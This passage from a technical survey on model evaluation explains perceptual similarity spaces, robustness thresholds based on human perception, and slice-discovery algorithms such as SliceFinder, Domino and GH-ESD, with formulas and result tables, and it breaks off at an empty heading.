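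*s*ₐ(*i*, *j*) = sum over all *d* of (*m*ₐ(*d*) × *w*ᵢ(*d*)) × (*m*ₐ(*d*) × *w*ⱼ(*d*)).

The more similar two of the faces are, the more likely the annotator is to pick the third:

P(*k* is the odd one out) = exp(*s*ₐ(*i*, *j*)) / (exp(*s*ₐ(*i*, *j*)) + exp(*s*ₐ(*i*, *k*)) + exp(*s*ₐ(*j*, *k*))).

Suppose there are two dimensions, "elderly" and "facial hair", and three faces have the values (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1). For an annotator who gives both dimensions full weight, the first two faces have a similarity of 4, the last two 1, and the first and third 0. The formula gives a 94% chance that this annotator picks the third face. If another annotator gives "elderly" a weight of 0.5, the similarity of the first two faces drops to 1, and the first and third faces become equally likely picks, at 42% each.

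Training starts with 128 dimensions and penalizes values above zero, so a dimension tends to remain only if it helps predict the judgments. A version without masks kept 22 dimensions and predicted 61.9% of the judgments that Andrews and colleagues had set aside for validation, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Eight of the 22 dimensions were near-duplicates of another one, so there are fewer than 22 distinct attributes.

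People often disagree about the odd one out, which limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. To estimate this limit, Andrews and colleagues made 1,000 new triplets from the same faces and had 22 to 25 people judge each. Someone who always predicted the most popular answer would be right 65.5% of the time. Models with masks reached or passed this limit, which is possible because it applies to predictions that ignore who is judging, whereas a mask helps predict a particular person's choice. The 61.9% for the version without masks comes from different triplets, so the difference between the two figures only roughly indicates how much that version was missing.

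The dimensions have no names at first, so Andrews and colleagues showed people faces sorted by their value on each dimension and asked for descriptions. Many answers were the usual demographic categories: male, female, Black, white, East Asian, South Asian, elderly and young. Others described face shape, baldness or facial hair. Two dimensions corresponded to smiling and neutral expressions, so some annotators had evidently not followed the instruction to ignore expression.

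The method therefore recovers familiar categories more than it replaces them, but it recovers them as scales, so one face can be slightly elderly and another very elderly. The scales also make sense to people who don't know what each one is supposed to measure. Andrews and colleagues asked participants to place new faces along each unlabelled dimension, next to the faces they most resembled. Similarities calculated from these placements correlated at 0.83 with those calculated from the network's values.

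An evaluator could use the dimensions as axes straight away, because the network can grade any new photo of a face. It is an open question whether the dimensions would reveal larger error gaps than ordinary labels. Andrews and colleagues used them to classify faces and compare the make-up of datasets, not to find a model's errors.

Labels also influenced which dimensions could appear. An attribute can become a dimension only if it varies among the photos and people notice it. Andrews and colleagues chose their photos from 56 groups defined by estimated ethnicity, gender and age, so it is not surprising that these attributes appeared as dimensions. A collection that varied mainly in scars or skin conditions would probably have produced other dimensions.

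### Whose perception does the space record?

A perceptual space, the set of graded dimensions fitted to people's judgments, depends on who those people were. Andrews and colleagues tested a model with a mask for each annotator, and it predicted 61.7% of judgments on 56 new faces. When they shuffled the annotators, so that the model used somebody else's mask for each judgment, accuracy fell to 52.8%.

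Part of this difference was associated with the annotators' backgrounds. Andrews and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from an annotator's mask which of two groups the annotator belonged to, such as Americans or Indians. The AUROC was 0.86 to 0.88 for nationality and ancestry, where 0.5 is chance. People from different countries evidently weighted the same facial attributes differently. A space without masks averages over these differences, so it mostly reflects whichever group made most of the judgments.

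Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) found in *AlignFace* that the weights also depend on whether the face is from the viewer's own racial group. Their participants saw a face with two edited versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. White and Asian participants were influenced more by facial proportions and forehead height when judging faces from their own group, and more by skin colour and cheek shape when judging faces from the other group. A space built from White annotators' judgments of Asian faces will therefore probably give more weight to skin colour than one built from Asian annotators' judgments of the same faces.

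Huang and colleagues conclude that one universal measure of similarity is not enough. Their data covers 120 people's faces and supports a comparison of only two groups, so it provides little evidence about how anyone else sees faces. They also left out comparisons on which 30% to 70% of participants chose the same version. Some of those splits may have occurred because the groups disagreed, in which case the study understates the differences between them.

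A space can also predict people's judgments well without representing faces as people do. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with the same architecture but trained on different tasks, such as identifying people, classifying objects or reconstructing pictures. All six predicted human judgments about equally well on random synthetic faces seen from the front. On pairs of faces selected because the networks disagreed about them, some networks did clearly better than others, and none fully explained the judgments of the 864 participants.

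Evaluators choosing slices are often interested in unusual inputs, and a perceptual space that has passed a test on random faces may still put unusual faces in the wrong place. Before using such a space, they should test it on the pairs where rival spaces disagree.

Some psychologists doubt that a space can represent similarity at all. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that human similarity judgments break the rules of distance, such as the rule that A must be as far from B as B is from A. The formula above always gives the same similarity in both directions, and the odd-one-out task would not reveal the problem because it does not test whether direction matters. For slicing, this objection matters less than the choice of annotators, because a dimension can be a useful axis even if the space as a whole is only an approximation.

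### People and networks on the same task

Researchers can also run the odd-one-out task on a model and compare its dimensions with people's. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, did this for everyday objects. The human data was a public collection of 4.7 million judgments on pictures of 1,854 objects. The network was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, which cannot answer questions. Mahner and colleagues therefore simulated its choices:

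1. They recorded the network's activations, in the layer just before the output, for 24,102 pictures of the same objects.
2. For each triplet, they calculated the similarity of every two pictures from those activations.
3. They took the two most similar pictures as a pair and counted the remaining one as the odd one out.

They generated 20 million choices this way and fitted dimensions to both sets with the same method. The human choices produced 68 dimensions and the network's produced 70.

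Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, rated each one as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food" or "technology"), mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while most of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from pictures with text. The experts worked in the same laboratory, but a check based on a text embedding gave broadly similar results.

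The network resembled humans less in the direct comparison than its dimensions had suggested. The overall patterns of similarity for humans and the network had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched pair of dimensions reached 0.80, and the other pairs matched progressively less well. Even a good match could be misleading. One of the network's dimensions looked like a counterpart to the human dimension for animals, but some pictures of animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high. An "animals" slice based on that dimension would therefore miss some animals and include cages.

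Mahner and colleagues had also tested the network's dimensions with two usual methods, heat maps of the important parts of a picture and pictures generated to score as high as possible on a dimension. Both made the dimensions look consistent. The mismatch appeared only when they compared the network with people, using a set that included pictures on which the network and people disagreed.

Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time and recorded how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizable share of triplets, people and the network chose the same odd one out, but different dimensions mattered to the choice. Agreement on answers is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the attributes people use. A network that sorts pictures by appearance may also make errors that cluster by appearance, for example on thin, curved objects. Slices based on meaning would scatter those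 errors among tools, plants and jewellery.

Newer models that handle both pictures and text seem closer to people. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes a study by Du and colleagues, who had ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 do the odd-one-out task. Each model's choices produced 66 dimensions that people could easily interpret and that aligned strongly with the dimensions from human choices.

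E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, measured how often three versions of Qwen3-VL, an open Chinese model, made the same choice as people. The table gives the percentages for 453,642 triplets kept out of training. Guessing would score 33.3%, and because people disagree with each other, the best possible score is about 68.7%.

| Size (parameters) | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After training on human dimensions |
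|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 billion | 40.5 | 52.3 | 57.0 |
| 30 billion | 37.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 |

Reasoning improved agreement far more than the training did. A low score for immediate answers therefore reflects how the model was asked as much as what it represents. These models are also small, and the strongest current models may well agree with people more often.

E and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL using 66 dimensions from the human data. For each triplet, they found the dimension that mattered most to the human choice and had a language model write an explanation based on it. They then trained Qwen3-VL on both the choices and the explanations. Giving the 4-billion-parameter model only the name of that dimension, without this training, lowered its score from 53.4% to 49.0%. Apparently a model can be told which attribute matters and still not apply it as people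 do.

A low score on this task measures disagreement with people rather than error. For example, pairing a lemon with a tennis ball because both are yellow is not a mistake, even if most people would pair the lemon with an orange. The dimensions are also limited to what distinguishes everyday objects. E and colleagues warn that the dimensions may not cover the abstractions needed for mathematics or complex geometry, so they offer little help to someone slicing a reasoning test.

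### Setting requirements by what people can see

Human perception can also determine how much distortion a model should withstand. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that changes to a picture that don't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect a machine's either. The evaluator then tests the model on the slice of all pictures whose distortion doesn't change people's decisions.

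This requires a scale of distortion that matches human vision. The settings of an editing program won't do, because the same increase in brightness can improve a dark photo and ruin a bright one. Hu and colleagues instead define the visual change between an original picture *x* and a distorted picture *x*′ as

Δ(*x*, *x*′) = 0 if people cannot see the change or it improves the picture, and 1 − VIF(*x*, *x*′) otherwise.

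Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing formula that estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains in a copy. It is 1 for a perfect copy and close to 0 for one that keeps almost none of that information.

Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 participants online to find out how much distortion people tolerate. Each picture appeared for 0.2 seconds, and participants said whether it contained a car. Each of eight distortions had 1,000 pairs of original and distorted pictures, and five people judged each picture. The researchers sorted the pairs by amount of visual change and used a statistical test to find the amount at which people's performance dropped. They did this separately for accuracy and for consistency, meaning how often people gave the same answer to the distorted picture as to the original.

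| Distortion | Accuracy threshold | Consistency threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifts in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The thresholds differ a lot between distortions, so a single limit would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. They also depend on the pictures, and in a second dataset with much lower resolution, the accuracy threshold for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. So a company with a new kind of camera would have to repeat the experiment.

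For distortions up to the accuracy threshold, the model must be at least as accurate as it is on the original pictures. For distortions up to the consistency threshold, it must keep its original answers as often as it does when the distortion is barely visible. The second requirement can be checked without correct labels, as in CheckList's invariance tests.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This result makes the classifiers look worse than they are. On higher-resolution pictures, ResNet50, a standard network, correctly classified 99.5% of the originals and 99.1% of those with tolerable noise. Given the uncertainty Hu and colleagues report for that comparison, a model would have to score about one percentage point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones to pass, which is impossible for a model that already gets 99.5% of the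 clean ones right. To be usable, the requirement would have to allow a small drop in accuracy or be checked with a larger test.

But some failures did occur under changes that people tolerate. On the low-resolution pictures, a model called RLAT fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under such changes in contrast. The method also ranked the models' reliability differently from the standard benchmark. For JPEG compression, RLAT ranked first of seven on the benchmark but fifth on Hu and colleagues' accuracy requirement. The benchmark uses five fixed strengths of each distortion, which either leave out part of the range that people tolerate or go beyond it.

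The thresholds come from glimpses of 0.2 seconds, a duration Hu and colleagues chose to make the comparison between people and machines fair. A driver can look at a frosty scene for longer and would probably recognize a car through heavier frost, so a system could meet the requirement and still miss cars that a careful driver would see. The experiment also tested only car recognition, and a pedestrian or a road sign may become unrecognizable at a different point.

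Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the threshold with a comparison over the whole range, from an intact picture to one with no visual information left. They tested 7,718 people on 14 distortions and 16 kinds of object, and drew one curve for people's accuracy and another for each model's. Their main score is

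1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the model's) / (area under the human curve).

A model scores 1 if it is at least as accurate as people at every level of distortion. None of the tested networks matched people at every level, although a few did slightly better than people at some levels. Like the earlier thresholds, the score covers only changes to pixels, such as noise and blur. It doesn't apply to a rotated picture or a new camera angle, because VIF cannot measure those changes.

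Evaluations of newer models still use fixed levels of distortion. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests 13 models on 19 distortions at five levels each. Adding ranges based on human tolerance would separate failures on pictures that people can still read from failures on pictures that nobody can.

However, human perception is not always more sensitive than a model's. *DistortBench* (2026) asked people and vision-language models to identify the type of distortion in a picture. People recognized the excessive smoothing left by noise removal 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%. But people recognized excessive colour saturation only 25% of the time. The human figures are rough because the study used 256 pictures for 27 types of distortion, or about nine pictures each.

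Shen and colleagues also found that several kinds of noise affected people in much the same way but networks differently. They suggest saving money by measuring people's tolerance once for each group of similar distortions. That is reasonable for measuring people, but an evaluator still needs to test the model on each kind of noise separately. Putting them all in one slice because they look alike would average the model's poor results on some kinds of noise with its good results on others.

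## How do algorithms find slices that nobody has named?

Slice discovery leaves the choice of attributes to an algorithm, which searches for groups of inputs on which the model does badly. The algorithm can only find slices that its description of the inputs can express. That description may come from the columns of a table, a model's embedding, or sentences that a language model writes.

### Searching combinations of labels

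The columns in a table of census records already have names, so nobody has to invent attributes. But the columns can be combined in a huge number of ways, and a model may be weak on only one combination. SliceFinder searches the combinations automatically. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates it on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The paper measures the model's errors by log loss, which is 0 for a perfect model and 0.69 for one that gives every answer a 50% chance.

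| Slice | People | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Professionals | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The effect size compares a slice with everyone outside it and takes account of how much individual losses vary:

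effect size = √2 × (loss(*S*) − loss(rest)) / √(variance in *S* + variance in the rest).

Professionals have a higher loss than men but a smaller effect size, because men are compared with women, on whom the model does unusually well.

SliceFinder starts with slices that have one condition, such as "doctorate". It keeps a slice if the effect size exceeds a threshold the user sets and a statistical test suggests the difference is not due to chance. It then adds a second condition to the slices it did not keep, then a third, and stops when it has as many slices as the user requested. This favours large slices with short descriptions. Testing so many slices would normally produce false alarms. With a 5% risk per test, eight tests have a 34% chance of at least one. SliceFinder therefore allows a limited amount of risk for the whole search. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery restores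 part of it.

Chung and colleagues also tried grouping similar records into clusters. The clusters had an average effect size of about zero because the procedure did not use the model's errors.

SliceFinder never refines a slice it has already kept. If it reports men, it will not go on to examine men with doctorates, even if the model does far worse on them. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replaced the threshold with a score that weighs a slice's error rate against its size. If the slice contains |*S*| of the *n* inputs,

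score(*S*) = α × (err(*S*) / err(all) − 1) − (1 − α) × (*n* / |*S*| − 1).

The stop-sign detector makes 100 errors on 1,000 photos, 60 of them on the 100 snowy photos. With α = 0.95, the weight in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, snow scores 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 9 = 4.3. The slice "bad weather", with 300 photos and about 69 errors, scores 1.1, so the search correctly ranks snow higher. The weight must be above 0.5, because at 0.5 even a slice containing every error scores only zero.

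SliceLine finds the highest-scoring slices without checking every combination of conditions. Photos that show both snow and darkness are a subset of the snowy photos, so they can't be more numerous or contain more errors. SliceLine uses such limits to calculate the best score a combination could reach. If that score is too low to make the final list, it skips the combination and every more specific version of it. It skips only slices that can't make the list, so it gets the same result as a complete search. In one advertising dataset with 192 million rows and 76 million possible conditions, only 209 conditions covered enough rows to matter. SliceLine searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a small cluster of computers.

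SliceLine doesn't test whether a slice's high error is due to chance. Sagadeeva and Boehm think that a minimum slice size and human inspection make chance findings unlikely. That is reasonable for datasets with millions of rows, but the minimum can be as low as 32 rows, and among thousands of slices that small, some will have very high error by chance.

Both methods can find a combination that nobody had considered, but every condition in it is a label that somebody chose to record. Photographs usually don't come with a table of labels. *Demonstration of VCR* (Xu, Dhanani and colleagues, 2024) builds one by cutting each picture into segments, clustering the segments by their embeddings and using each cluster as a column. VCR names the clusters only after forming them, using the closest word in a list, and users can correct wrong names. A search over the columns might then report that a detector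 does badly on objects that overlap three segments of people and none of cars.

### Clustering the tested model's activations

Other methods search an embedding directly for regions where the model performs poorly, without using the table. One obvious choice is the tested model's own embedding. Many labelled classes contain unlabelled subgroups, and when a model performs differently on them, researchers call this hidden stratification. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) argue in *No Subclass Left Behind* that the model's activations must distinguish such subgroups. A classifier's answer depends only on the activations in the layer before the output, so if the model does worse on one subgroup than another, their activations there must differ, and a larger performance gap requires a larger difference.

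Their method, GEORGE, uses this in four steps:

1. It trains a classifier in the usual way.
2. It records the activations in the layer before the output and compresses them to a few dimensions.
3. It clusters the inputs of each class separately. It chooses the number of clusters automatically and splits them further where that reveals small groups.
4. It treats the clusters as slices and trains a new classifier to do as well as possible on the worst of them.

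Sohoni and colleagues checked the clusters against subgroups with known labels. The table gives the precision and recall of the best-matching cluster for each subgroup. At least one cluster matched or exceeded these values in every training run, except for the digit 8 (80% of runs) and the skin lesions (70%).

| Subgroup | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | 1% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
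| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, using another model's embedding | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The clusters contain most of the weak subgroup but often include many other examples. Waterbirds on land make up only about a fifth of the cluster that contains most of them, and the easier birds in it raise its accuracy, which hides part of the problem. The classifier was right 97.3% of the time overall and 76.8% on the worst cluster, but only 63.3% on the worst true subgroup. The argument from activations explains why the subgroups separate at all, but it doesn't imply that they separate cleanly.

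GEORGE's most impressive find was a subgroup of skin lesions that was missing from the labels Sohoni and colleagues started with. A model that distinguished malignant from benign lesions had an AUROC of 0.957. About half of the benign photos showed a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify, and without these photos the AUROC fell to 0.922. In most runs GEORGE also split the benign photos without a patch into two clusters. One cluster consisted mainly of lesions that doctors had biopsied, and on these the AUROC was 0.875. Sohoni and colleagues could recognize this subgroup because the dataset recorded which lesions had been biopsied.

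GEORGE clusters each class separately, so it cannot return a slice that spans several classes. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, removed this restriction and built the errors into the search. Their algorithm moves a "spotlight" through the activations to find the region where the model does worst. With *x*ᵢ for the activations of input *i*, the spotlight gives that input a weight of

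*k*ᵢ = max(1 − τ × ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖², 0),

where μ is the centre and τ determines how narrow the beam is. The algorithm adjusts both to maximize the weighted average loss,

(sum of *k*ᵢ × lossᵢ) / (sum of *k*ᵢ),

while keeping the total weight above a minimum. Without the minimum, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst input. It starts wide enough to cover the whole dataset and narrows gradually. To find another slice, the algorithm reduces the losses of the inputs it has already lit and starts again. d'Eon and colleagues settled on a minimum of 2% of the data for pictures and 5% for everything else, since smaller spotlights showed no visible theme and much larger ones took in too much.

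On a classifier that predicts gender from photos of faces, the method's five spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly covered, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The algorithm had no labels for age or race, and no labels existed for poses or shadows. On a model that rates Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the first spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which the model nearly always rated negative. Reading the reviews with the highest losses would not have revealed this, because most of those were mislabelled, such as a furious review with four stars.

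People name these slices by looking at them, so they can only name patterns they recognize. d'Eon and colleagues noticed that one spotlight on chest X-rays picked out images with a letter "R" at the side. They are not radiologists, so they could not tell whether the other spotlights had a medical theme.

The activations also limit what a spotlight can find. A bird classifier that relies only on backgrounds may barely represent the birds, in which case no spotlight on its activations could separate one kind of bird from another. d'Eon and colleagues warn that a biased representation could hide an important failure in this way.

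### Domino: embed, cluster, describe

Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, avoids this limit by using a different model's embedding. It uses CLIP for ordinary photos. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, it uses similar models that the team trained on this data and the doctors' reports about it.

Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups. For each input *i*, let *z*ᵢ be the embedding, *y*ᵢ the correct label and *ŷ*ᵢ the tested model's prediction. Domino looks for the groups *S*ⱼ that maximize

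sum over *i* of log [ sum over *j* of P(*S*ⱼ) × P(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) × P(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^γ × P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^γ ].

P(*S*ⱼ) is the share of the data in group *j*. The next term is high for inputs near the group's centre in the embedding, which keeps the group coherent. The last two terms are high for inputs whose label and prediction are typical of the group, which groups together inputs that the model got wrong in the same way. Spotlight uses only the loss, so it doesn't distinguish a missed car from a false alarm, whereas Domino tends to put them in different groups.

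The weight γ sets the balance between coherence and shared errors. Suppose the model predicts "no car" for 90% of group A and 10% of group B, and the groups have the same mix of labels. A photo for which it predicts "no car" then fits A nine times better on the last term. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which raises that ratio to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A weight this large makes sense because the embedding usually has 128 dimensions, each of which contributes its own factor. They advise users to lower γ if the slices look incoherent and raise it if the model does well on them. Domino fits 25 groups and returns those where the predictions differ most from the labels.

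To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, which removes what the whole class shares. It then picks the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the result. The candidate phrases for one set of photos were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on Wikipedia, while those for X-rays came from radiologists' reports.

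In one audit, Domino found slices suggesting that a standard image classifier struggled to recognize racing cars and cars photographed from the inside. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* points out that a self-driving car company may not care about the missed interiors, but a Formula 1 broadcaster would certainly care about the missed racing cars.

Researchers had mostly judged earlier methods by whether their slices looked sensible, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large test with known answers. They trained 1,235 models on data they had manipulated so that each model would perform poorly on a slice that was already labeled. Most classify photos, 221 classify chest X-rays and 30 classify brain recordings. The last column shows how often Domino's top phrase was the slice's exact name or a synonym, which they measured only for photos.

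| Slice type | What the researchers did to the training data | Models | Named exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Made a subgroup only 1% to 10% of its class | 202 | 34.7% |
| Correlation | Made another attribute go together with the label | 706 | 41.0% |
| Noisy label | Gave 1% to 30% of a subgroup wrong labels | 327 | 39.0% |

Domino found 36% of the slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues report in one place that the best earlier method found no more than 23%, and in another that it was 12 percentage points behind Domino, or 24%. Their headline result is that Domino named the slice exactly in 35% of settings, which matches the lowest of the three rates in the table. Johnson and colleagues later studied whether people correctly describe such slices when they look at them.

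The correlation slices make up more than half of the test, but they are weak evidence for Domino. On photos with these slices, a trivial method that sorted inputs by correct label and prediction, ignoring the embedding, did better. This is expected, because if a model has learned that people in glasses wear ties, its false alarms will mostly be people in glasses, and an evaluator can find the slice by looking at them. Domino's mixture model is valuable for the other two types, rare and noisy-label slices. On photos with those slices, 64% of its ten top-ranked inputs belonged to the true slice, about twice the share for GEORGE, the next-best method, which used the same embedding.

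### What another model's embedding adds

Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared embeddings while keeping the mixture model fixed. They measured the share of the top ten inputs that belonged to the true slice. With the trained photo models, CLIP did nearly 15 percentage points better than the tested model's own activations, but BiT, a large image model trained without captions, did as well as CLIP. CLIP beat BiT, by 9 points, only when they replaced the trained models with simulated predictions. Stanford AI Lab's summary, that embeddings combining pictures and text win by at least 9 points, leaves out the tie with the trained models.

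So the improvement on real classifiers came from no longer using the tested model's own activations, and it didn't require text. One likely reason is that the tested models were small networks trained from scratch on a single task. A network can detect cars without representing whether a car is a racing car, while a large general model represents many such distinctions. A powerful model's own activations might do much better than these did, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

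The tested model's activations performed much closer to CLIP on correlation slices. A model that relies on glasses to detect ties has to represent glasses. A model's activations are therefore most informative about the attributes it uses, even wrongly, and least informative about those it ignores. Evaluators have good reason to look at the activations when they suspect that a model relies on a misleading clue, but another model's embedding is better for finding a rare subgroup that the model never learned to recognize.

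GEORGE's results are more mixed. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered BiT's embedding, precision for blond men rose from 0.14 to 0.93. Retraining on those clusters raised accuracy on blond men from 40.3% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% reached with true labels. Retraining on clusters from the model's own activations raised it to only 53.7%. But on the other three datasets, GEORGE worked better with the model's own activations. No embedding is best for every task, and Sohoni and colleagues leave choosing one automatically to future work.

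### Writing the candidate attributes first

A cluster has no name until someone describes it. Some newer methods reverse the order and write down the possible weaknesses in words, then collect the inputs that fit each one. GH-ESD does this for object detectors, which have to find each object in a picture as well as identify it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a study from Apple, describe three stages:

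1. **Write hypotheses.** A language model receives a description of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also captions objects in a sample of the pictures, and the language model turns recurring attributes into further hypotheses.
2. **Match.** For each object and each hypothesis, the vision-language model answers whether the hypothesis fits. Its probability of "yes" rather than "no" becomes a score from 0 to 1.
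3. **Verify.** GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis only if the detector's errors become more common as the score rises.

Each hypothesis is thus a scale on which objects are scored. To verify it, GH-ESD orders the objects by score, measures the slope within a sliding window, and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope is high enough. This test is loose, because one window can produce a steep slope by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test that required a strong and statistically significant correlation. It performed just as well, so evaluators can use it without losing performance.

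Existing benchmarks covered whole pictures rather than individual objects, so Zhang and colleagues built a new one, GESD. They ran four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 pictures. Three experienced researchers studied the errors and defined 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours marking which objects belonged to which slice. The table shows the share of each method's top-ranked objects that belonged to the true slice, averaged over the detection slices.

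| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2 (combinations of tags) | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| FACTS (clusters in an embedding) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

HiBug2 also uses a model to label each object, but the labels are separate tags, and it searches combinations of them much as SliceFinder does. Tags can record that a bicycle is partly hidden and that a person is present, but not that the person is hiding the bicycle. They also can't easily express "a dumpster that looks like a truck", which is another weakness of the detectors. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% were relevant to a true slice, compared with 74% of GH-ESD's 102. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged relevance, but it had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have favoured them.

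The low score for FACTS is less informative because FACTS classifies whole pictures. To apply it to a detector, Zhang and colleagues counted a picture as an error if the detector got any object in it wrong. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of whole pictures, FACTS, Domino and GH-ESD all scored a perfect 1.00.

Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's general knowledge. It scored 0.62 on the top ten objects with only the hypotheses from the task description, 0.21 with only those from captions, and 0.73 with both. The axes are therefore largely difficulties that people had already written about. Knowing them can still help someone fix a detector. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector with more weight on pictures of bicycles partly hidden by people, its average precision on bicycles rose to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle pictures. But the approach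 is less suited to finding failures that nobody would expect, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the list of hypotheses may be incomplete.

A model that generates pictures does not need a test set, because the evaluator can write any prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this freedom to search far more widely in *Failure Atlas*. Their method, FailureAtlas, starts with 758 things, such as "dog" or "tower", and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and actions. A language model proposed the vocabulary, and Chen and colleagues added common terms from captions and an existing benchmark. They left out proper names and very specific terms.

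FailureAtlas tests each subject, such as "dog," alone, then with one attribute, then with two. For every prompt, the tested model generates 25 pictures, and a vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about what they show. The prompt counts as a failure if the success rate is below 80%. If "dog" fails, FailureAtlas skips "jumping dog" and every other prompt about dogs. This saves time and isolates the simplest failing concept. A small network learns from earlier results which prompts are likely to fail, and testing those first finds failures about twice as fast. The table shows the results for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

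| Prompt | SD1.5: failures | SDXL Turbo: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Thing alone | 162 of 758 (21%) | 91 of 758 (12%) |
| With one attribute | 113,418 of 134,816 (84%) | 108,111 of 150,170 (72%) |
| With two attributes | 133,850 of 303,893 (44%) | 331,740 of 889,487 (37%) |
| Total | 247,430 | 439,942 |

SDXL Turbo is the better model but has more failures in total, because it passed more of the simple prompts and FailureAtlas then tested it on many more complex ones. The failure rate drops at two attributes because the prompts with two attributes had already passed in simpler form. Both generators are several years old, so the specific failures, such as an unrecognizable screwdriver, are mainly of historical interest.

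The totals may also be too high. The automatic judge agreed with people on 96% of things but only about 85% of attributes. If the judge wrongly rejected 15% of correct attributes, a perfect generator would score 85% on them, barely above the cut-off, and would fall below the cut-off on attributes that are harder to judge. A team using such a list should look at the pictures before acting on any entry.

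Chen and colleagues then searched a sample of SD1.5's training captions for the concepts that the model had failed on. Things and attributes that it drew badly were rarer on average, which suggests that it was trained on too few examples of them. But it also failed on "badminton" and "sensor", which were fairly common. Chen and colleagues rightly say that more data would not necessarily fix a failure on a rare concept.

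### Benchmarks with known answers

In 2018, Chung and colleagues tested SliceFinder by choosing random slices of the census data, scrambling the labels in them, and measuring how well it recovered those slices. But the model also had weak slices of its own, and the test counted these as mistakes when SliceFinder returned them, a problem the later benchmarks share.

The same happens in Domino's test. A model that Eyuboglu and colleagues made weak on people with glasses may also be weak on blurry photos, and a method that returns the blurry photos gets no credit. Domino's 36% success rate therefore understates how often it returns a real weakness, by an unknown amount. The simulated predictions avoid this problem by scattering all other errors at random. In GESD, Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer. Both solutions make the scores easier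 to interpret, but they remove the unnamed failures that slice discovery is supposed to find.

These benchmarks can also overstate how well a method works. Their correct answers are slices that people have labelled, so each one is something people can see and put into words. Methods based on captions or on a language model's sentences are good at finding such slices. If a detector fails on photos from one make of camera, its own activations could reveal this better than CLIP's embedding does, but none of these benchmarks would show that advantage.

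Researchers could instead collect new data, apply the slicing function that a method has found, and measure the error gap again. The slices wouldn't need names, so a method would get credit for finding the camera as well as the glasses.

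## How far can a discovered slice be trusted?

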